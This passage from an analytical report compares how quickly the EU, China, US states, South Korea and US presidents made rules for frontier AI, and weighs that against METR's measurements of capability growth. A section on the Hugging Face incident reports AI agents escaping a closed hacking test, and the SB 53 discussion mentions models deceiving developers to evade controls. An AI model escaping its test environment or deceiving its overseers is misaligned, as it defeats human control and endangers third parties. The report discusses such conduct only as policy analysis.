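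The exemption made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with a finished product. But a test that can damage a stranger's computer is dangerous before any product exists, so the Act's wording exempts an activity that its purpose would cover. The EU's Court of Justice followed the law's purpose in the gene-editing case, but the AI Act's exemption depends on when an activity takes place, which leaves judges less room for interpretation.

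### Why the high-risk duties moved

The high-risk rules have been in the text since 2021 and will be the last to apply. Much of the delay comes from technical standards. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. European standards bodies are supposed to supply these details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have complied. Without such a standard, companies have to guess what an inspector will accept.

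The Commission asked the standards bodies for this work in May 2023, a year before the Act passed, and wanted it by April 2025. The committees, which work by consensus and rely largely on experts lent by companies, missed that date and expected to continue well into 2026. In September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed a delay, but stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. The Commission was already considering a "stop the clock" proposal, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

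Late standards were a good reason for a delay, but not the only one. Dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause that July, and many governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and still listed them as a draft at the end of July.

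The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. It wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Ministers agreed their position on 13 March 2026 and reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May. They fixed the two latest dates as the start dates, which lets companies plan but gives them no more time if the standards are late again. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect. The stand-alone duties would otherwise have started six days later.

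The amendment took seven months and ten days from proposal to adoption, less than a fifth of the time the Act had taken. Everyone involved knew that if it missed the 2 August deadline, companies would be bound by duties that lawmakers had already agreed to postpone. It is also much easier to change the date of existing duties than to devise new ones.

But the lawmakers also added one new prohibition. Around the new year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission's November proposal contained no ban on AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the Council wrote one into the May deal, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It helped that hardly anybody defended the practice and that a suitable bill was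 already going through the legislative process.

### The lags counted

The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to Council approval, compared with an average of 17 months for EU laws agreed at first reading and 22 months for the Digital Services Act. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect 63 months after the proposal. The table shows the time elapsed, to the nearest month, from several other possible starting points.

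| Start event | Council approval, 21 May 2024 | Model duties apply, 2 August 2025 | Enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 19 February 2020 | 51 months | 65 months | 77 months |
| GPT-3 on sale, 11 June 2020 | 47 months | 62 months | 74 months |
| Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 37 months | 51 months | 63 months |
| ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | 18 months | 32 months | 44 months |
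| GPT-4 released, 14 March 2023 | 14 months | 29 months | 41 months |

The EU looks quick if the lag is counted from the release of ChatGPT. It agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models in just over a year and adopted them in 18 months, whereas the Digital Services Act came ten years after Facebook reached a billion users. GPT-4 may be the fairest starting point for the upper tier, since it was probably the first model on sale above the threshold, and the EU adopted the rules only 14 months after its release. But these lags are short because a bill was already in Parliament when the models appeared. The white paper and the proposal are also poor starting points for the model rules, because neither contained any.

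Whichever starting date is used to measure the lag, it includes a long wait between adoption and enforcement. The EU adopted the AI Act 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and another 26 months passed before it could enforce the Act against a model's developer.

For the high-risk duties, the lag from proposal to application is 79 months. Negotiation and approval took 37 months, and the wait for entry into force took another 2. The original preparation period was 24 months, and the postponement added 16. More than half of the lag therefore comes after lawmakers approved the Act.

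### Did the long negotiation help?

Kutterer sees Parliament's slow start as an advantage because it gave members the chance to take account of new AI and a fast-moving international debate. The dates support her view, since the EU would have adopted the Act in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, if it had taken the average 17 months. The ministers' drafts from that year suggest that the Act would have set some duties for general-purpose systems in high-risk uses, but left the details for later and given developers an easy way to avoid them.

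The EU could then have amended the law, so the long negotiation should be compared with passing an act quickly and correcting it later. If the Commission had proposed the correction on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and it had taken 17 months, the EU would have adopted it in August 2024, the month the actual Act entered into force. By then, the high-risk rules would have been law for almost two years. This timing is generous, because the Commission normally prepares a proposal for a year or more. With a year of preparation, the rules for AI models would have become law in August 2025 and applied later still. The long negotiation probably brought those rules forward but delayed everything else in the Act.

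The timing was also luck, since nobody slowed the Act down to wait for better models. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, the same 37 months would have produced a law that barely addressed it.

Tekla Emborg sees the same history as a failure. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), she argues that the 2021 proposal did not anticipate large language models and that this gap troubled negotiators until the last weeks. She is right about the gap, but the speed of technology does not fully explain it. GPT-3 had been on sale for ten months when the Commission published its draft, and for 17 when Slovenia excluded general-purpose AI from the text. Officials knew that such models existed and judged that the law did not need to cover them. ChatGPT changed that judgment mainly by bringing a model to 100 million people, so wide use prompted the rules, as it had with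 the Dutch windmills.

Emborg's case is stronger for the period after December 2023. The negotiators could respond to new technology only while they were still negotiating the text. The final version included a research exemption for testing, which lawyers were using against the Commission within three years. Emborg wanted the Commission to have wide powers to update the Act without a new law. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, but not the research exemption, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again to close that gap.

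## Frontier AI rules that were made faster

The EU took 51 months to get from its first draft of the AI Act to binding duties for general-purpose models. China took four months to get from a first draft to binding rules for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound. The table shows how long five measures took from first formal draft to legal effect, to the nearest month. The last column shows the time to legal effect from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, also to the nearest month.

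| Measure | First draft | Adopted | In effect | From first draft | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months | 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months | 37 months |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 31 May 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 20 months | 38 months |
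| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months | 49 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 months | 32 months |

The EU took by far the longest to make its rules, counting from the first draft. Counting from ChatGPT's release, only China was faster, because the EU had started drafting early. The order changes again for enforcement, since California could fine developers from January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could.

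### China's four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final version with six other agencies. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must train their models on lawfully obtained data and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms.

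These duties mostly concern what the public reads and sees. The measures do not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, and they exempt research and services not open to the public. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the country and have no duties under the measures until it launched a public service.

The month of comments changed the text. The draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version calls for effective steps to improve accuracy instead. It also drops the three-month deadline for companies to retrain a model that produced banned content.

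The regulator also had recent rules to build on. It had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and its rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media had applied since January 2023. Work on a general AI statute has been much slower. China's cabinet put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but sent no draft to the legislature in either year.

### California's second attempt

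State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Cloud companies would have had to check who was renting very large amounts of computing power. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were.

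Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI. The report appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and in July he added its main duties. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must follow this framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It imposes no shutdown requirement and no duties on cloud companies. Wiener's July amendments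 would also have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the American states. The most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice became law. Twenty AI companies had signed voluntary commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so they were already familiar with the idea of publishing a safety framework when Newsom signed SB 53. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but under the act it risks a fine if it ignores its framework or lies about it.

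New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, mostly along the lines of California's SB 53, and to cut the top fine to $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than SB 53 requires in most cases. An early version also required outside audits, but the final law does not. Illinois, however, had approved a bill by June 2026 that makes such audits compulsory, according to CSIS, so states can pass more than disclosure rules.

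### South Korea's long first draft

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers much more than frontier models. It promotes the industry, regulates "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree, must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

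The National Assembly passed the act by 260 votes to 1, less than seven months after a member introduced the first of the bills merged into it. The vote came twelve days after the Assembly impeached the country's president, which suggests that hardly anyone was still arguing about AI. But members of the previous Assembly had been introducing AI bills since July 2020. A subcommittee merged seven of them in February 2023, and they all lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Counted from July 2020, the lag until the act took effect is about 66 months, which is longer than the EU's.

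### Orders from two presidents

American presidents can act without waiting for Congress by using powers that existing laws give them. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within 90 days, the companies had to start reporting their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order did not let the government block a model's release.

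President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finished it.

Trump's order on frontier models followed Anthropic's release of Mythos to a limited group of users in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. White House officials then considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he signed one on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May.

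Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), could move quickly partly because it required little of anyone. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly rules out using the section on this review to create a compulsory licence. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that version, was pleased that companies could take part "without delaying new model releases".

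Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration took a much harsher step when the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar people who were not US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Both models went offline as a result, according to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. He sees this as evidence that a new law is needed, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule and could choose only between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers around the world. But the directive also shows that the government could restrict a frontier model about two months after its limited release by stretching an old power.

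### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began when AI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Politicians reacted within days. The table includes later proposals on the same subject, although some of them probably had other causes too.

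| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Bill | In committee |
| 3 August | Fifteen US states demand answers | Statement | California has sued OpenAI under existing law |
| September | AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Bill | Blocked in September |
| September | British parliamentary committee calls for an AI law | Recommendation | Not binding |
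| By November | EU demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding demand under the AI Act | Commission preparing formal investigations |

None of these responses was a new binding rule. The measures with legal force came from authorities acting under existing statutes, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. An OpenAI spokesman quoted by Boone said the company had also published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and complained that California was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

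The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after the disclosure. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) connects the bill with the attack, but Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had drafted it earlier. A copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public. In the statement issued by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter praised the two men for acting "before a crisis forces the question", though only the drafting came before the disclosure.

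The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to be able to suspend users' access, stop the system and shut it down, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it $20 million a day.

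The department would have to write the detailed rules within 90 days of the act becoming law. Working rules would probably take longer, given the usual comment period and agencies' record of missing such deadlines.

The bill might not have covered the attack that made it famous. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the model was still unreleased. It also counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The red-teaming exemption arguably ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but "other structured testing" has no such definition.

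SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it has a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in. The slow European act and the two faster American texts all left room for companies to treat testing as outside the rules, so speed does not seem to explain the gap.

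### Congress and the British Parliament

By early December 2026 the United States had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Bills not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

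*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown. A bipartisan House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would instead have the federal standards institute write guidelines for identifying AI agents and monitoring them in real time. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also preferred compulsory monitoring, arguing that the debate over kill switches missed the point because AI agents could not yet seize computers and resist being turned off.

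Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That may not make legislation easier, because Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so any frontier AI law will probably need his consent or many Republican votes.

The main obstacle to a federal law may be the treatment of state rules rather than AI itself. Republicans and the White House want a federal law that replaces state rules. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped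 states from adding obligations on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and replace only weaker ones, but the revised text was still unpublished when Broadband Breakfast reported on it a week later. Senators were negotiating their own draft, which would override state AI laws, give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

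This dispute gives both sides a reason to favor delay. Companies that dislike state rules can hope for a federal law that overrides them, and supporters of strict state rules may prefer no federal law to a weak one that overrides those rules.

Britain has no statute for frontier models either. It is among the slower governments to produce hard law, though it was among the fastest to produce soft law and an organisation to test models. In March 2023 the government decided to leave AI to existing regulators. That November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models with their developers' agreement. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill and an independent regulator. TechRadar's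 *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an opinion piece of 15 September 2026, reports that more than 70 members of both houses had separately backed regulation and that OpenAI endorsed the move.

### Why some measures moved faster

Most of the quick measures came from officials or agencies that already had the legal power to act, such as the Chinese regulator, both American presidents and the Commerce Department. The same was true of the American trading halts introduced five weeks after the 2010 flash crash. The difference also shows within China, where the regulator finished its measures in months while the general AI statute remained in the cabinet's plans.

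Rules can be made faster when fewer bodies must approve them, but the number of bodies probably matters less than whether any of them wants to block the rules. Seven Chinese agencies issued the 2023 measures, more than the three institutions that negotiate an EU law, but all seven answer to the same leadership and were unlikely to veto one another. South Korea's single-chamber Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in seven months, after its previous members had failed to agree on an AI law in almost four years.

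California offers the closest thing to an experiment on how a bill's demands affect the speed of lawmaking, because SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, had the same sponsor, a similar legislature and the same governor. SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom's desk about as quickly as SB 53, but its wider demands led him to veto it, which added a year. A study of completed laws would record SB 53 as taking nine months from introduction to signature and leave out SB 1047, which was introduced 20 months before SB 53 was signed.

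Every fast measure whose history is known also built on an earlier text. Wiener drew on SB 1047, New York borrowed from California, and the Chinese regulator drew on its rules on synthetic media. These measures look fast partly because the count leaves out the time spent on that earlier work. But the pattern suggests that a government can respond faster to the next incident by drafting rules before it happens, as Lieu and Moran did.

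A triggering event does not always produce rules quickly. Trump's order came about two months after Mythos, and the flash crash and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images both led to binding rules within a year. The Hugging Face attack was at least as alarming to many legislators, but four and a half months later Congress had passed nothing in response. In June 2026 CSIS reported that shutdown duties had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained one. A month later shutdown duties had sponsors from both parties in Congress, so the attack changed what politicians would propose, though it did not settle the argument over state laws.

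These conclusions rest on a few cases whose features overlap. China's measures, for example, were administrative and fairly narrow, drew on earlier rules, and followed the excitement over ChatGPT, so nobody can tell from that case alone how much each feature contributed to their speed.

### Rules that are easy to repeal

A common objection to fast measures is that the next government can remove them just as fast. Biden's executive order is a good example. Companies had begun to report under the duty it created, but his successor revoked it before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent rule. A company that expects this may do the minimum and wait for the next election.

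Being easy to repeal can also be useful, because it makes acting early less risky. The problem with Biden's order is that it was repealed because of an election rather than evidence about whether the reports were useful. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, before his officials could have reviewed what the government had learned from the reports.

Statutes can also be delayed or overridden. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by an amendment that took about seven months. A federal statute could override California's and New York's laws, and in December 2025 Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By contrast, China's measures are formally "interim", but in September 2025 the regulator added rules on labelling AI-generated content to them. How long a rule lasts seems to depend more on whether the people who can remove it want to than on how quickly it was made.

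Parts of a measure can also survive its repeal. The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order reappeared in California's and New York's laws and in South Korea's decree. The institute that his administration created to test frontier models continued under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These agreements are voluntary, unlike the reporting that Biden's order required.

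## Frontier AI's pace set against the time law takes

The lags in the histories of the internet, social media, biotechnology and AI run between different kinds of event, so they can't be compared to find which was longest. In the table, each lag runs from when the general public could first use the technology to when the EU adopted its main law on it. The last column runs instead to the date when companies or member states had to apply that law's main duties. Using only EU laws removes differences between political systems.

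| Technology | First open to the public | Main EU law | Lag to adoption | Lag to main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | CERN releases the web's software, 30 April 1993 | E-commerce directive, 8 June 2000 | 7 years 1 month | 8 years 9 months |
| Social media | Facebook opens to everyone, 26 September 2006 | Digital Services Act, 19 October 2022 | 16 years 1 month | 16 years 11 months |
| Biotechnology | US approval of human insulin, 28 October 1982 | Directives on modified organisms, 23 April 1990 | 7 years 6 months | 9 years |
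| Frontier AI | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | AI Act, 21 May 2024 | 1 year 6 months | 2 years 8 months |

The EU was much faster with AI than with the other three, and the order is the same with other reasonable dates. If the count starts in June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, AI's lag to adoption is three years and 11 months, a little over half the figure for the internet. Social media's lag is still 12 years if the count ends in 2018, when the EU extended its broadcasting rules to video-sharing sites.

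The AI Act had a head start because the Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. If the Commission had instead proposed it on the day of ChatGPT's release, and the EU had again needed 37 months, the lag would have been three years and one month. If officials had also first spent 30 months preparing the proposal, as they did for the crypto-asset regulation, the lag would have been five years and seven months, still the shortest of the four but no longer by much.

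Frontier AI law is early by European standards but late by those of Congress in the 1990s. Congress passed Section 230 two years and nine months after CERN released the web, but four years after ChatGPT it has not passed a statute on the safety of frontier models. In biotechnology, American laboratories had federal guidelines before anyone had a product to sell.

### How METR measures the pace of AI

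AI can change a great deal in 18 months, which is a short time for a law. The best-known measurement of that change comes from METR, a non-profit research group. METR's unit is a model's "50% time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to them:

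ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and METR estimates α and β from the results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes in a fraction of the human time.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, though the uncertainty range ran from under three hours to more than 12. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the exercise in January with a larger set of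 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 110 days and that the best models can do tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling rate is about twice as fast as the original estimate but slower than the 89 days METR reported in January, so the measured pace depends a good deal on which models and tasks are included.

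### What the time horizon leaves out

The human times for long tasks are the weakest numbers. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its new set has longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates, so the "working week" is a rough figure.

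The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the earlier analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the growth rate, but this has not been tested.

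A larger problem is that the original tasks are unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, with a result that a program can check, and they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November, METR added some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, although the best came close.

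Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google released on the work their employees give to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the horizon for such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. He derives his benchmark figures by converting scores on another index into METR's units, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that finding holds, the doubling time for messy real work is well above 3.6 months.

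### From under 1 to 100 per cent in eight months

Scores on other tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that an AI agent must solve without being told the rules or the goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But it scored 70.3 per cent on the foundation's standard setup.

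The setup, or "harness", is the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's version also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited those two changes with tripling an older model's score. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on OpenAI's, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

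On either harness, models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to mostly or fully solving it in eight months, a month less than California's SB 53 took from introduction to signature. Having two harnesses would complicate a law based on the score, though, because a duty that began at 65 per cent would have covered GPT-6 Astra on one and exempted it on the other. The test also can't be used to estimate a doubling time, because scores cannot rise above 100 per cent.

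### Counting a lag in doublings

METR's horizon has no such ceiling, so it can be used to measure AI progress during a legal lag. Over a lag L, a horizon with doubling time d doubles N = L/d times and so grows by a factor of 2^N. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to Council approval. With a doubling time of seven months, N is 37/7, or about 5.3, and the horizon grows about 39-fold. With the newest doubling time of 3.6 months, N is about 10.3 and the horizon grows about 1,240-fold.

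| Lag | L | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, draft to effect | 4 months | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| California's SB 53, first draft to effect | 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to approval | 37 months | 39-fold | 1,240-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | 512-fold | 185,000-fold |

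The seven-month column applies to the period in which the EU wrote the Act. OpenAI announced GPT-4o eight days before the Council approved the Act, and METR puts the model's horizon at five or six minutes. If horizons grew 39-fold over that period, the best models could handle tasks of eight or nine seconds when the Commission published its proposal. That would fit the Commission's decision to leave general-purpose models mostly unregulated.

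The other column is an extrapolation. If a similar negotiation began now, with models at a 40-hour week of human work, 39-fold growth would take them to about nine months of work and 1,240-fold growth to about 25 years. Nobody has measured a model on tasks anywhere near that long. Small errors in d also have large effects because d is in an exponent. If 3.6 months is wrong by 10 per cent, the 1,240-fold figure could be anywhere from 650 to 2,740.

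A more reliable way to use the formula is to hold N fixed. At the current pace, the EU would have to adopt a law within 19 months of proposing it for no more than 5.3 doublings to occur in between. Laws agreed at first reading take 17 months on average, so an ordinary bill could meet that deadline, but major ones have usually taken longer.

The pace may also change during the lag. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's models speed up its own research. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found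 most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Doubling the pace squares the growth factor for any given lag, so a 39-fold rise would become about 1,500-fold.

### Does a longer horizon need a new rule?

None of these factors measures danger or how much law a country needs. A model that can do two days of programming where its predecessor could do one may raise no legal question, like the electric can opener in Bennett Moses's example. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model with a five-minute time horizon as for one with a five-day horizon.

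Doubling a model's time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

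Risk can also grow faster than benchmark scores. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A lawmaker watching average scores might see only a modest improvement and miss that a successful attack had become likely.

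So N is best read as a warning about assumptions. It measures how far the technology may have moved since the drafters last looked, but not whether any clause depended on what they saw. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing did depend on it, since the exemption suits only models that cannot break out of a test, but the Act's requirement to keep documentation did not.

### When the threshold measures the wrong thing

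Compute thresholds express an assumption of this kind as a number, treating the amount of computation used in training as a sign of what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why this once worked well. Developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and larger training runs gave fairly predictable gains. These runs also needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so officials could tell which few companies were making the most capable models. American export controls on chips relied on the same link between computation and capability.

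Caputo argues that the connection between training computation and capability was weakening as the EU's rules for AI models were about to take effect. The latest large training runs had reportedly disappointed several leading companies. Usable text was also limited, with one estimate putting the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already training on about 15 trillion. Companies turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so use more computation after training.

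A threshold based on training compute can miss improvements that come from using more computation to answer each question. Training compute is calculated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. If its developer lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning per answer instead of 1,000, the computation per answer rises about a hundredfold and the model may become much more capable, but its training compute stays the same.

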